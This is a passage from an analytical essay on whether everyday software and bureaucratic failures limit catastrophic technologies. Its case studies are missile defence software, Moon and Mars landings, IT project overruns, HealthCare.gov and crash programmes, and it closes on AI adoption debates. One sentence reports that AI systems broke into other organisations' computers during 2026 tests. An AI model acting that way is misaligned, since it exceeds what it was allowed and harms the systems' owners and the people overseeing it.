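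The Shuttle's software is good evidence for Brooks's argument. Its specifications came to about one page for every ten lines of code, so deciding what the program should do was clearly a huge part of the job. But Fishman reports that the team that wrote it had cut its error rate by 90% in ten years, a tenfold improvement in reliability over almost exactly the period Brooks was writing about. The team did this through many small improvements, which is consistent with Brooks's claim because he ruled out only a single big one. His argument gives the sceptic a reason to expect slow progress, but it doesn't identify a level of reliability that nobody can reach.

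The limit on what people can know about reliability is stricter. To be 95% sure that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for about three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand. The National Research Council made the same point about the Shuttle and concluded that NASA had to rely on the quality of the process as well as on tests. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that voting doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody can show by experiment that programs fail independently at such low rates.

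The program may be as good as its builders hope, but they can't establish that by testing it. Whether they switch it on anyway may depend on how careful they are.

### Parnas and the missile shield

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative, as it became known, would have had to detect thousands of Soviet missiles, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at them, all within about half an hour. Two years later David Parnas resigned from the panel advising the project on its computing because he thought nobody would ever be able to trust the software. He had worked on military software for years and did not object to defence work in general.

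Parnas started from the observation that software, unlike most other engineered products, can fail on a case that lies between two it handles correctly. A bridge that holds ten tonnes and twenty will almost certainly hold fifteen, but a program can work for ten and twenty and fail for fifteen, because one wrong instruction may affect only that case. Large programs have far too many cases to test each one, so in practice people come to trust them by using them and correcting the mistakes they find.

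No one would have had that chance with the missile shield. Its builders could not stage a realistic nuclear attack or know what decoys and tactics the Soviet Union would use. The enemy would also be destroying parts of the system while it ran. If a serious bug appeared, the war would be over before anyone could fix it. Parnas did not think formal verification would help, since a proof needs a specification and the specification depended on what the enemy would do. He concluded that the United States could never rely on the shield enough to give up its own missiles.

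This is the strongest argument in the debate for a practical limit, because it identifies a barrier and explains why more money and talent would not remove it. It applies to far fewer programs than the argument from word processors does, because most software gets used many times before anyone's life depends on it, and Parnas did not object to software of that kind.

The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport group, replied that he was right to worry about one huge, tightly coordinated program, but that the military didn't have to build one. It could let many stations make their own decisions, test each station separately and accept that some would fail. With several layers of defence, later layers would stop warheads that earlier ones missed. If each of three layers missed 20% of the warheads, independently of the others, only 0.8% would get through, or 80 out of 10,000.

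Eighty nuclear explosions would still be a catastrophe, and the figure is right only if the layers fail independently. If a tenth of the misses have a common cause, such as a decoy that fools every layer, about 260 warheads get through. Knight and Leveson found such shared mistakes in programs that students wrote for a simplified version of the same problem, even though nobody was trying to deceive them. The Eastport group had a good answer to the worry that one bug would bring down the entire system, but a much weaker one to the worry that nobody could test the system against a real enemy.

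Nobody has built Reagan's missile shield, so nobody has directly tested Parnas's prediction. The project's cost, the end of the Cold War and the ease of adding decoys would have been enough to stop it even with perfect software, so the sceptic can't count it as a failure of software alone.

Smaller missile defences give better evidence. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, which it could store only approximately. After the system had run for about 100 hours, the error had grown to a third of a second, and the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place. The designers had not expected anyone to run the system for so long. Corrected software reached the base the next day. This is very close to what Parnas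 described. Real use exposed a mistake that testing had missed, and the correction arrived too late.

The United States has since built a system in Alaska and California to defend against a small number of long-range missiles. It has hit its target in only a little over half of its intercept tests since 1999, although its operators usually knew roughly what to expect. Many of the failures were in the hardware, but in a December 2004 test a software fault kept the interceptor from leaving its silo.

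Israel has done much better. Its Iron Dome system has shot down thousands of short-range rockets since 2011. In April 2024 Israel said that it and its allies had stopped 99% of more than 300 Iranian drones and missiles. In June 2025 it claimed a success rate of about 86% against more than 500 ballistic missiles. A government at war may overstate such figures, but most of the missiles clearly did not reach their targets.

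Parnas said that missile defence software can't be trusted before people have used it. Israel's success shows that such software can work, but it also fits his claim quite well, because Israel's engineers have had years of real attacks to learn from. A defence that lets through one conventional missile in seven still saves many lives, but the same success rate would be a disaster if the missiles carried nuclear warheads, and there might be no second attack to learn from.

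The argument applies differently to weapons because an attacker, unlike a defender, may need only one of several attempts to succeed.

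## What failed planetary landings show

A lander is one of the better examples a sceptic can choose because it gets only one attempt. Capable people build it at great expense, all its parts have to work together, and a mistake usually ends the mission. But to learn how often landings fail and why, we need to study the successes as well as a few famous crashes.

### Why a landing is hard

Nobody can fly a Mars lander from Earth. NASA's Perseverance took about seven minutes to get from the top of the atmosphere to the ground in 2021, and its radio signals took about eleven minutes to reach Earth, so the descent was over before controllers heard that it had begun. Signals from the Moon arrive in little more than a second, but even that is too slow for the last moments of a descent. On Apollo 11, Neil Armstrong took over the controls and flew past a field of boulders. A lander without a crew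 needs software that can steer it away from such hazards.

A Mars lander arrives at around 20,000 km/h. A heat shield removes most of that speed, and a parachute opens while the craft is still moving faster than sound. The shield then drops away, a radar detects the ground, the parachute separates, and engines slow the craft for landing. As with the 100-part machine, every step has to work. The Moon has no air to slow a craft down, so a lander there has to do all its braking with its engine, and it doesn't have enough fuel to climb back up and try again.

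Engineers can test parts of a planetary landing mission on the ground. *Private Griffin moon lander gets put to the test* (Gohd, 2026) describes how a NASA laboratory exposed a new Moon lander to the temperatures, shaking and noise it will meet on its trip. But no laboratory can combine weak gravity, unfamiliar ground and months of spaceflight in one test. Engineers use simulations to connect the separate tests, but these include only the conditions the engineers thought of.

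### The landing record since 2013

The table lists every robotic craft that began its final descent to the Moon or Mars from 2013 to October 2026. "First" means the operator's first attempt at that body. The operators themselves reported most of the causes.

| Date | Lander and operator | Body | Attempt | Outcome | Cause of the trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2013 | Chang'e 3, China | Moon | First | Success | |
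| Oct 2016 | Schiaparelli, European Space Agency | Mars | First | Crash | Overloaded rotation sensor led to a false altitude |
| Nov 2018 | InSight, NASA | Mars | Later | Success | |
| Jan 2019 | Chang'e 4, China | Moon | Later | Success | |
| Apr 2019 | Beresheet, SpaceIL (Israel) | Moon | First | Crash | Restarting a failed motion sensor led to engine shutdown |
| Sep 2019 | Chandrayaan-2, India | Moon | First | Crash | Excess thrust, and software that corrected too slowly |
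| Dec 2020 | Chang'e 5, China | Moon | Later | Success | |
| Feb 2021 | Perseverance, NASA | Mars | Later | Success | |
| May 2021 | Tianwen-1, China | Mars | First | Success | |
| Apr 2023 | Hakuto-R 1, ispace (Japan) | Moon | First | Crash | Software rejected correct altitude readings |
| Aug 2023 | Chandrayaan-3, India | Moon | Later | Success | |
| Jan 2024 | SLIM, Japan | Moon | First | Partial | Lost thrust from one engine, landed on its nose |
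| Feb 2024 | Odysseus, Intuitive Machines (US) | Moon | First | Partial | Laser altimeter left disabled before launch, tipped over |
| Jun 2024 | Chang'e 6, China | Moon | Later | Success | |
| Mar 2025 | Blue Ghost 1, Firefly (US) | Moon | First | Success | |
| Mar 2025 | Athena, Intuitive Machines (US) | Moon | Later | Partial | Noisy altimeter and poor light, tipped over |
| Jun 2025 | Resilience, ispace (Japan) | Moon | Later | Crash | Laser altimeter gave valid readings too late |

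Nine of the 17 attempts succeeded, three partly succeeded and five ended in crashes. The partly successful landers came to rest in the wrong orientation but still sent data from the surface. Space Daily's *Every private lander that reached the lunar surface before 2025 either crashed* (2026) explains that a lander on its side may not be able to point its solar panels, antennas and instruments where they need to go. The partial successes varied widely. SLIM met its main goal of landing within 100 metres of its target, coming down about 55 metres away, whereas Athena worked for less than a day.

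The success rate is therefore 53% on a strict count and 71% including partial successes. Three more craft were lost before they began their descent: Japan's tiny Omotenashi in 2022, Russia's Luna 25 in 2023 and the American company Astrobotic's Peregrine in 2024. Counting them as failures lowers the strict figure to 45%.

In January 2026, *Moon rush* listed several private landers due to attempt a landing that year. Foust (2026) reports in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* that by late October none of the four that NASA was counting on had launched, and that China had postponed its Chang'e-7 mission.

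First attempts succeeded three times out of nine, and later ones six times out of eight. Experience seems to help, but the numbers are small. If experience made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time. China and NASA, which had no failures in this period, also made five of the eight later attempts. Everyone else succeeded once in seven first attempts and once in three later ones.

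### Three crashes with a false altitude

The Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is too old for the table but is the classic case. A false touchdown signal probably made its computer shut off the engines too early. In a March 2000 review, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, described how this could have happened. When the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, the jolt could trigger the magnetic sensor in each leg for a few hundredths of a second. The software checked the sensors 100 times a second and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. At 40 metres it began to act on that record, so a false touchdown recorded earlier would shut off the engines.

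Engineers knew that the sensors could give false signals. The requirements for the whole spacecraft were that the software should not use the sensor data until the spacecraft was just above the ground, but the document the programmers worked from didn't mention false signals. A test of the legs could have revealed the mistake, but somebody had wired the sensors incorrectly, and after correcting the wiring the team did not repeat the part where the legs unfold.

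Europe's Schiaparelli sent data almost all the way down, so investigators had much more evidence. When the parachute opened in October 2016, the craft swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor stayed at its maximum reading for about a second, and the software kept adding up that reading as if it were accurate. The software therefore calculated that the craft was tilted by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

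This mattered once the radar switched on, because the computer calculated altitude by multiplying the distance along the radar beam by the cosine of the beam's angle from the vertical. At 165 degrees, the cosine is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 km becomes an altitude of minus 3.9 km, which would put the craft underground. The software had no check to reject an impossible altitude, so it released the parachute, fired the engines for three seconds instead of about thirty, and switched to the program for working on the ground. Schiaparelli fell from about 3.7 km and hit Mars at roughly 540 km/h.

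The first lander from ispace, a Tokyo company, failed in almost the opposite way. In April 2023 it flew over the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 km, and its altimeter correctly measured the change. The software was designed to ignore a broken sensor. Because the reading differed so much from the software's altitude estimate, the software ignored the altimeter from then on. The lander finished its planned descent about 5 km above the Moon, continued down slowly until it ran out of fuel, and fell. The company had changed the landing site after finishing the design, and its simulations hadn't adequately covered the ground along the new route.

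NASA's software accepted a false reading and ispace's rejected a true one, so a general rule to trust sensors more, or less, would have saved only one of the two craft. Their designers needed to know in advance what a leg does when it unfolds or what an altimeter measures at the edge of a crater. Cantrill's engineers met the same kind of surprise with their voltage regulator, but they could try again the next morning.

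### How India recovered

India's space agency, ISRO, lost its Chandrayaan-2 lander in September 2019. It did not publish the full inquiry, but its chairman, S. Somanath, explained the main findings in 2023. The engines had pushed slightly harder than expected, and the resulting errors built up because the craft had to hold steady to take pictures before it could correct them. When it then needed to turn quickly, the software limited how fast it could turn. The craft was also trying to reach a landing area only 500 metres square, and had to speed up to get there when it should have been slowing down.

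For Chandrayaan-3, ISRO enlarged the landing area to 4 km by 2.4 km, almost 40 times the original size. The new lander had more fuel, stronger legs, extra solar panels and a laser instrument that measured its speed over the ground. Engineers removed one of the five main engines and changed the software to cope with larger errors. They also hung a test version from a crane and flew the sensors on a helicopter. Somanath called this a "failure-based design", because the team assumed that sensors, engines and calculations would go wrong and asked whether the lander could still land.

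The lander touched down in August 2023, making India the first country to land near the lunar south pole, as Outlook India's *China's New Lunar Mission Will Conduct Environment And Resource Surveys* notes. The recovery took four years and about $75 million. One success doesn't prove that the design is reliable, but the recovery counts against the premise that an integrated technology needs high reliability in every part. Although ISRO improved some parts, much of its work went into a lander that could survive when a part performed poorly.

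### Landing the same rocket hundreds of times

SpaceX's Falcon 9 has a very different history. Its booster, the large lower section of the rocket, falls back after launch and lands upright on a pad or a ship. Five of the first nine landing attempts, in 2015 and 2016, ended in a crash. On the first attempt, the booster ran out of the hydraulic fluid that moved its steering fins, so SpaceX carried more on the next flight. On another, a leg failed to lock and the booster fell over.

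By August 2024 SpaceX had landed 267 boosters in a row. A run that long would have had less than a 5% chance if the true failure rate had been above about 1.1%. Then a booster tipped over on its landing ship, and SpaceX launched again three days later.

The early crashes cost little because a booster tries to land only after it has done its main job, the launch that customers have already paid for. When a landing succeeded, engineers could take the booster apart and look for wear. Landing attempts were also frequent. Spaceflight Now's *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin’s moon landers* (2026) lists SpaceX's fiftieth launch of the year for its Starlink satellites alone on 30 May, an average of one every three days.

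Boosters have a better landing record partly because of repeated attempts and partly because they come down on a flat surface in a known place, with satellite navigation and weather reports. A company may not need to make all the attempts itself. In July 2026, China's Long March 10B landed its booster on its first flight, more than ten years after SpaceX had shown how to do it and after other Chinese rockets had crashed trying.

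### What explains the failures

China and NASA together succeeded in all seven of their landing attempts, while everyone else succeeded in two out of ten. If the failures came from a general limit on complicated machines, we would expect them to be spread across operators. If the operator made no difference, the chance of both China and NASA having a perfect record would be about 1 in 540. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the two best operators were picked out after the results were known. Older cases also fit badly with a general limit. NASA landed five of its seven Surveyor craft on the Moon in the 1960s, with far worse computers. It also corrected several faults in the design of the Mars Polar Lander and landed a sister craft, Phoenix, in 2008. InSight used much of the same design ten years later.

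Low budgets explain some of the failures. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team judged that the programme behind the Mars Polar Lander was underfunded by at least 30%. NASA's recent private landers were deliberately inexpensive. Foust describes the agency's original approach as "shots on goal", which meant buying many low-cost missions and accepting that some would fail. Only one of the first four fully succeeded, which partly reflects NASA's choice to tolerate failures. Bugs in a word processor reflect a similar choice.

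Spending doesn't predict the results very well. The first ispace mission cost more than $100 million, according to TRT World's *Private Japanese lunar lander heads toward a touchdown*. India spent less on Chandrayaan-3. NASA paid Firefly about $101 million for Blue Ghost 1, which Dinner (2026) calls the first completely successful commercial Moon landing mission in *Private Blue Ghost moon lander passes critical review ahead of 2029 launch*. It had paid Intuitive Machines about $118 million for Odysseus, which tipped over. These payments don't cover everything the companies spent, so the comparison is rough.

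Inexperience is a better explanation, though Firefly succeeded on its first attempt while ispace and Intuitive Machines had trouble on their second. Experience can also be lost. Luna 25, Russia's first lunar lander since 1976, crashed four days before Chandrayaan-3 landed. Luna 25's engine had run for 127 seconds instead of 84 during a change of orbit. The Soviet Union first landed a spacecraft on the Moon in 1966, but that experience would not have helped Luna 25 if the people who knew how to do it had retired.

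Even good operators have made too few landings to show that they are reliable. If each Chinese landing had only a 55% chance of success, China would still have a one in twenty chance of five successes in a row. To be 95% sure that a lander works at least 99% of the time, engineers would need about 300 landings without a failure. At the combined pace of all operators over the past 13 years, that would take more than 200 years.

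Operators can't easily attempt landings more often. China stopped the launch of Chang'e-7 a few hours before lift-off in August 2026, and the landing site will not have similar light again until November 2027, according to Exame's *Adiamento da Chang’e-7 abre espaço para EUA chegarem antes ao polo sul* (2026). Money also limits how many failures a company can learn from. TRT World quotes the chief engineer of ispace's American subsidiary, who said the company did not have "infinite funds".

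China's record is the main problem for this explanation, since China landed on the Moon four times in eleven years without losing a craft. Its engineers must have done something right that did not depend on flying often, though they may also have chosen easier targets. According to The Planetary Society's *Chang'e-7*, China's earlier missions had landing areas several kilometres across, and all of them avoided the polar regions. Chang'e-7 will be a harder test because it is supposed to land within 100 metres of its target near the south pole.

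NASA now seems to favour repeated flights. KSL's *The most complicated launch campaign ever* (2026) reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, rejects the idea that more time, more money and "flying less" make missions safer. Foust writes that the agency wants ten robotic landings in 2028. If landers fail because they fly too rarely, their success rate should rise noticeably within a few years of such a programme. The sceptic's case would be much stronger if ten landings a year still produced about five failures.

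Plans for crewed landings include much less practice. NASA requires SpaceX and Blue Origin to fly an uncrewed demonstration before astronauts use their landers. China plans an uncrewed landing in 2028 and a crewed one before 2030, according to Nautilus' *The U.S.‑China Moon Race Has Reached a Critical Stage* (2026). One rehearsal can reveal a serious mistake, but it provides very little evidence about the success rate.

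### Which dangerous technologies resemble a lander

A catastrophic technology resembles a lander if its builders can't rehearse all of it and can't recover from a failure. Someone planning a surprise attack to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons can test each missile but can't rehearse the whole attack, and if the attack fails, the enemy will strike back. A defender has the same problem with the missile shield that Parnas criticised.

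Other technologies are more like a booster, in that developers can learn from many attempts. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, so its weapons designers had many failures to learn from. Someone who breaks into computers can try thousands of targets and lose almost nothing when an attempt fails. AI developers train one model after another and keep what works. An engineered disease falls somewhere in between. A laboratory can repeat most of the work in private, but nobody can fully test how a disease spreads among people without releasing it.

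The builders of a technology can also have many attempts to make it work, as with a booster, while everyone else has only one chance to deal with the result, as with a lander. Engineers might fail a thousand times to make a replicator without doing any harm, but if the next one worked and escaped, the people trying to contain it might get only one chance.

Failed landings therefore offer some reassurance about the first kind of technology and very little about the second. Even for the first kind, the reassurance is limited, because operators succeeded in a third of their first attempts to land on the Moon or Mars. The same success rate would be alarmingly high for a weapon that could kill most of humanity.

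## Whether bureaucratic failure limits what a society can build

The Mars Polar Lander's programmers never received the warning, which was a failure of organisation as much as of software. Sceptics could argue that such failures would limit what a society can build even if every program ran perfectly.

An invention has no effect until somebody finds the money, hires the people, divides the work among them and makes the pieces fit together. Only large organisations can do this for an advanced technology, and they tend to do it slowly and badly. Each department knows part of the problem, nobody wants to give the boss bad news, and the people who learned from one project have left by the time the next one starts. A government that can't successfully order a payroll system is very unlikely to build Moravec's robot industries. Cleverer inventors wouldn't help much, because the difficulty is getting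 people to work together.

### The record of large IT projects

The best evidence on whether bureaucratic failure limits what a society can build comes from Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier, who study large projects at Oxford. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) examined 1,355 public-sector IT projects that cost $130 million on average. The typical project stayed within its budget and took only 24% longer than planned.

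Average cost overruns on IT projects are much worse than the typical case. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but the average final cost was 1.8 times the estimate (2.1 for public projects and 1.4 for private ones). These averages give a tiny job the same weight as a huge one, and the worst proportional overrun was on a job estimated at $1,500 that ended up costing $425,000.

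A minority of projects cause most of the trouble. *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) reports that of 4,677 projects with usable figures, 1,870 went over their estimates and 495, about 11% of the total, cost more than twice their estimates. Among these 495, the overruns roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that a project costs more than x times its estimate is (x/2)^−1.3. By this formula, about 41% of the projects that double in cost go on to quadruple, and about 12% reach ten times the estimate. More projects exceeded ten times their estimates than the formula predicts.

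Flyvbjerg and his colleagues think this happens because the parts of an IT system depend on each other, so a problem in one causes problems in others. They showed with a computer simulation that such chain reactions can produce the pattern. Perrow described much the same mechanism in accidents. Flyvbjerg's team also found no significant change in the size of overruns over the 13 years, which supports the complaint that organisations don't learn, although the projects may have become harder in the meantime.

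The true record is probably worse than these figures. Only 29 of the 367 companies the researchers approached agreed to provide data, and companies that keep good records may also run better projects. The sample also leaves out cancelled projects, which is a serious gap for the sceptic because they are the best evidence that an organisation could not build something. An overrun shows only that it could not predict the price. Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* reports other researchers' finding that 97% of nuclear power projects went over budget, as did every Olympic Games they studied, though the Games still took place.

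Flyvbjerg and his colleagues also mention that only 35% of the US Defense Department's IT projects were within budget in the 2020 fiscal year. Whatever causes these overruns has not prevented the department from operating submarines that can destroy most of the world's large cities.

### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov is a better case for the sceptic than an ordinary overrun, because at first the website didn't work. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required the federal government to run a website where people could buy private health insurance if their state had not set up its own. The job went to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an agency of the health department. CMS awarded 60 contracts to 33 companies, according to *Federal Marketplace Inadequacies in Contract Planning and Procurement*, a report by the department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

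In a longer case study, HHS OIG (2017) interviewed 86 people who had worked on the website. CMS had hired no company to coordinate the others and did the job poorly itself. The company that built the login system did not know that every visitor would have to pass through it, so it planned for too few. Officials kept changing the requirements well into 2013. Outside reviewers warned that the project was in trouble, but officials took little action, partly because they were used to trouble on large projects. Less than five days before the launch, officials discovered that the site could handle far fewer people than planned and asked a supplier to double its capacity in 72 hours. The supplier did so, renting planes to bring in equipment.

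HealthCare.gov opened on 1 October 2013. About 250,000 people tried to use it at once, five times as many as CMS had expected, and the site began to fail within two hours. Six people managed to choose an insurance plan that day.

Three weeks later the government brought in a new manager and a group of engineers from technology companies. At first they often had to watch CNN to find out whether the site was working. They installed monitoring tools, moved the main teams to one place and assigned work by skill, regardless of employer. They repaired the existing code, while other teams built replacements for critical parts in case the repairs failed. The site worked 42% of the time in early November and over 90% by the end of the month. When the first enrolment period ended in March 2014, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan.

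The repair was incomplete and expensive. In February 2014 the system still could not resolve about 2.6 million cases where an applicant's details did not match government records. The estimated value of the six main contracts rose from $464 million to $824 million. That is 1.8 times the original figure, which matches the average in Flyvbjerg's sample.

One CMS official told the inspectors, "CMS didn't need a technological surge, we needed an organizational surge." The sceptic is therefore right about the cause of the failure. But the government was able to improve its organisation within two months, once everybody could see that the site was broken. This was easier with a website than it would be with a lander, because a website can fail every day and be restarted the next morning.

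### Two crash programmes

The US government has also built very difficult things quickly. The US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in the summer of 1942 and tested an atomic bomb in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Most of the money went to making fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction.

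In 1942 nobody knew which way of making the bomb's fuel would work, so the project's leaders built plants for several methods at once. In Tennessee, one plant separated the useful form of uranium with giant magnets, and another forced uranium gas through very fine barriers. Construction of the gas plant began before anyone had a good enough barrier. In Washington state, reactors turned uranium into plutonium. In 1944, with the uranium plants behind schedule, the Army added another that used heat. None of the uranium plants could enrich the uranium enough on its own in time, so workers passed partly enriched uranium from one to the next.

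The project's first large reactor unexpectedly shut down soon after starting in September 1944, because the reaction produced a form of xenon that absorbed neutrons. Engineers at the chemical company DuPont had insisted on building about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and filling the extra channels solved the problem.

A report to President Roosevelt in December 1942 listed about $500 million of spending on the project, and the final cost was roughly four times that. By the formula above, only about 4% of the IT projects overran that badly. Anyone who judged the project by its budget in 1944 would have thought it was failing.

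Operation Warp Speed followed a similar plan in a democracy at peace. The US government announced it in May 2020, aiming to have 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine available by January 2021. The programme supported six vaccines of three types and paid for manufacturing before the trials had finished, although the doses of any vaccine that failed would have to be thrown away. Regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years to develop. Pfizer, whose vaccine came first, had turned down government money for development and accepted only a large advance order, so the speed wasn't entirely due to the programme.

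Warp Speed was much less impressive once the vaccines left the factory. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a dose by then. Six companies could develop vaccines largely on their own, but thousands of hospitals, pharmacies and local health departments had to give the injections.

### What the crash programmes had that HealthCare.gov lacked

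Priority and money explain part of the difference, but HealthCare.gov was one of the president's most important projects and had hundreds of millions of dollars. It had no single measurable goal, such as making a bomb explode or preventing illness among people vaccinated in a trial. CMS had to satisfy a long law, dozens of states, insurance companies and the tax authorities, and some of their demands changed while the programmers were working.

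The other difference was a willingness to waste money. The Manhattan Project paid for several ways of making fissile material when one would have been enough, and Warp Speed bought doses that it might have to destroy. CMS had almost no backup when its site failed. During the repair, managers adopted both features of a crash programme, probably unintentionally. They watched one number, the share of time that the site worked, and they paid for duplicate systems. They also postponed less urgent parts of the site, such as a section for small businesses.

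A weapons builder may therefore have an easier organisational task than a health ministry. A weapon has one purpose, and its builders don't need to please the public or make it work with old computers in fifty states. Moravec's robot industries would be more like HealthCare.gov, because so many different parts would have to fit together.

The comparison between a website and two crash programmes is biased because people remember these programmes for their success. The United States also spent about 15 years and $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, and President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961 before any plane had flown on nuclear power. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but more than forty years later there is no approved vaccine. The two successful programmes also began with much of the science in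 place. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and vaccine researchers had worked on messenger RNA for decades and knew from related viruses which protein to target.

How much this bias matters depends on the claim. One real success, even a hand-picked one, is enough to refute the claim that bureaucracy makes such projects impossible. But the two successes are almost no help in estimating how likely the next crash programme is to work, because a government could have tried twenty programmes and failed at eighteen, and historians would still tell the same two stories. The search for an AIDS vaccine suggests that money and urgency work much better when the remaining problems are mainly engineering problems.

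### AI as normal technology

Warp Speed's slow distribution suggests a more modest argument, that society can be slow to use something even when a state builds it quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument about AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to bring large economic and social changes, but over decades.

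"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Progress at one stage does not remove the delays at the next. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after owners rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and managed workers.

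Safety concerns cause further delay, and past failures give hospitals good reason to be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program from the medical software company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant the doctor had already noticed the problem.

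This is a claim about pace, and unlike the argument from word processors, it doesn't depend on technology working badly. Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025. They wrote that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep improving rapidly, so they told readers not to join their side merely because a new model, GPT-5, had been disappointing. They also acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI systems learned to improve themselves.

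### Adoption and output in 2026

Many people can use a technology without using it much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. They are right that the second figure is a better measure of AI's effect on the economy.

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to survey figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, half of all firms would use AI in less than five years, though a firm counts even if it uses AI in only one part of the business. The consulting firm McKinsey (2026) reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27%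 a year earlier. The share of companies that saw any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Software is a harder test of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because AI is very good at writing code and few regulations stand in the way. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

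Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, offer an explanation. They compare this kind of work to a sandwich, in which the outer layers are deciding what to make and delivering it, and the middle is carrying out the decision. AI shrinks the middle, but they expect the outer layers to resist automation however capable AI becomes. By Brooks's arithmetic, if coding takes 36% of a project's time and becomes 2.8 times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.3 times as fast, which would produce 30% more releases. The 2.8 figure treats a measured 180% increase in activity as an increase in speed, and that 180% is a maximum, so the match is only suggestive.

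These figures support the pace claim so far, but they cover a short period. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. The objection is fair, because we would expect slow growth in profits and releases over a year or two both if Narayanan and Kapoor are right and in the early years of something much faster. A better test of their forecast will come if AI also begins to do a large share of the deciding and delivering.

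### Who can act without waiting for society

A factory owner who waits thirty years to rearrange his machines delays only the changes that depend on factories like his. An AI laboratory can adopt its own product as soon as the product works. Anthropic (2026) said in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company measured this itself, and writing 80% of the code does not mean contributing 80% of the progress. Still, this shift in coding took only a little over a year in an organisation that understands the technology and has strong reasons to use it.

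The risks of AI can appear during development as well as deployment. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic systems broke into other organisations' computers during tests, before any customer had decided whether to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oversimplified when they wrote in their guide that the benefits and risks of AI appear when people deploy it, not when they develop it.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument but not their view of the dangers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asked whether AI is normal at all and worried about its use in cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They conceded that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption.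 They said their argument about misuse had always been separate and depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders.

This concession means that slow institutions can protect us from only some dangers. They may delay the gradual handover of decisions to machines that Joy's essay described, because that requires millions of people to change how they work. A criminal looking for flaws in a hospital's software needs only a computer and a target. A state falls somewhere in between. Its army can be as slow as any ministry, but the Manhattan Project shows that a government can set up a separate organisation and give it whatever it needs. Secret weapons programmes can also have organisational troubles, as those of the Soviet Union and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did, but the public's reluctance to adopt new technology doesn't slow them down.

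Narayanan and Kapoor answer that society can make attacks harder to carry out. For years, programs that search for software flaws have been far better at it than unaided people. Attackers and defenders could both download these programs freely, but defenders had better access to their own systems, so software became safer. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information from an AI system, so governments can check orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances. These measures are sensible and would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

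But somebody has to carry them out, and here bureaucratic failure works against safety. Narayanan and Kapoor want better protection for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which would require Congress to provide money and many agencies to cooperate. They admit that the federal government has a poor record at this kind of work. They also estimate that AI models available to everyone are at most a few months behind the best ones, so defenders may have only that long to prepare for a new capability. The government took three and a half years after the Affordable Care Act became law to open HealthCare.gov, and another two months to make it work.

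## How much integration a catastrophe needs

Protecting thousands of hospitals and power stations takes a lot of cooperation. The argument from everyday failures makes two separate assumptions about causing a catastrophe, that it also takes a lot of cooperation and that every part of the effort has to work reliably. Nuclear weapons support the first, since only large organisations have ever built them, but they are strong evidence against the second.

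### Why destroying can be easier than building

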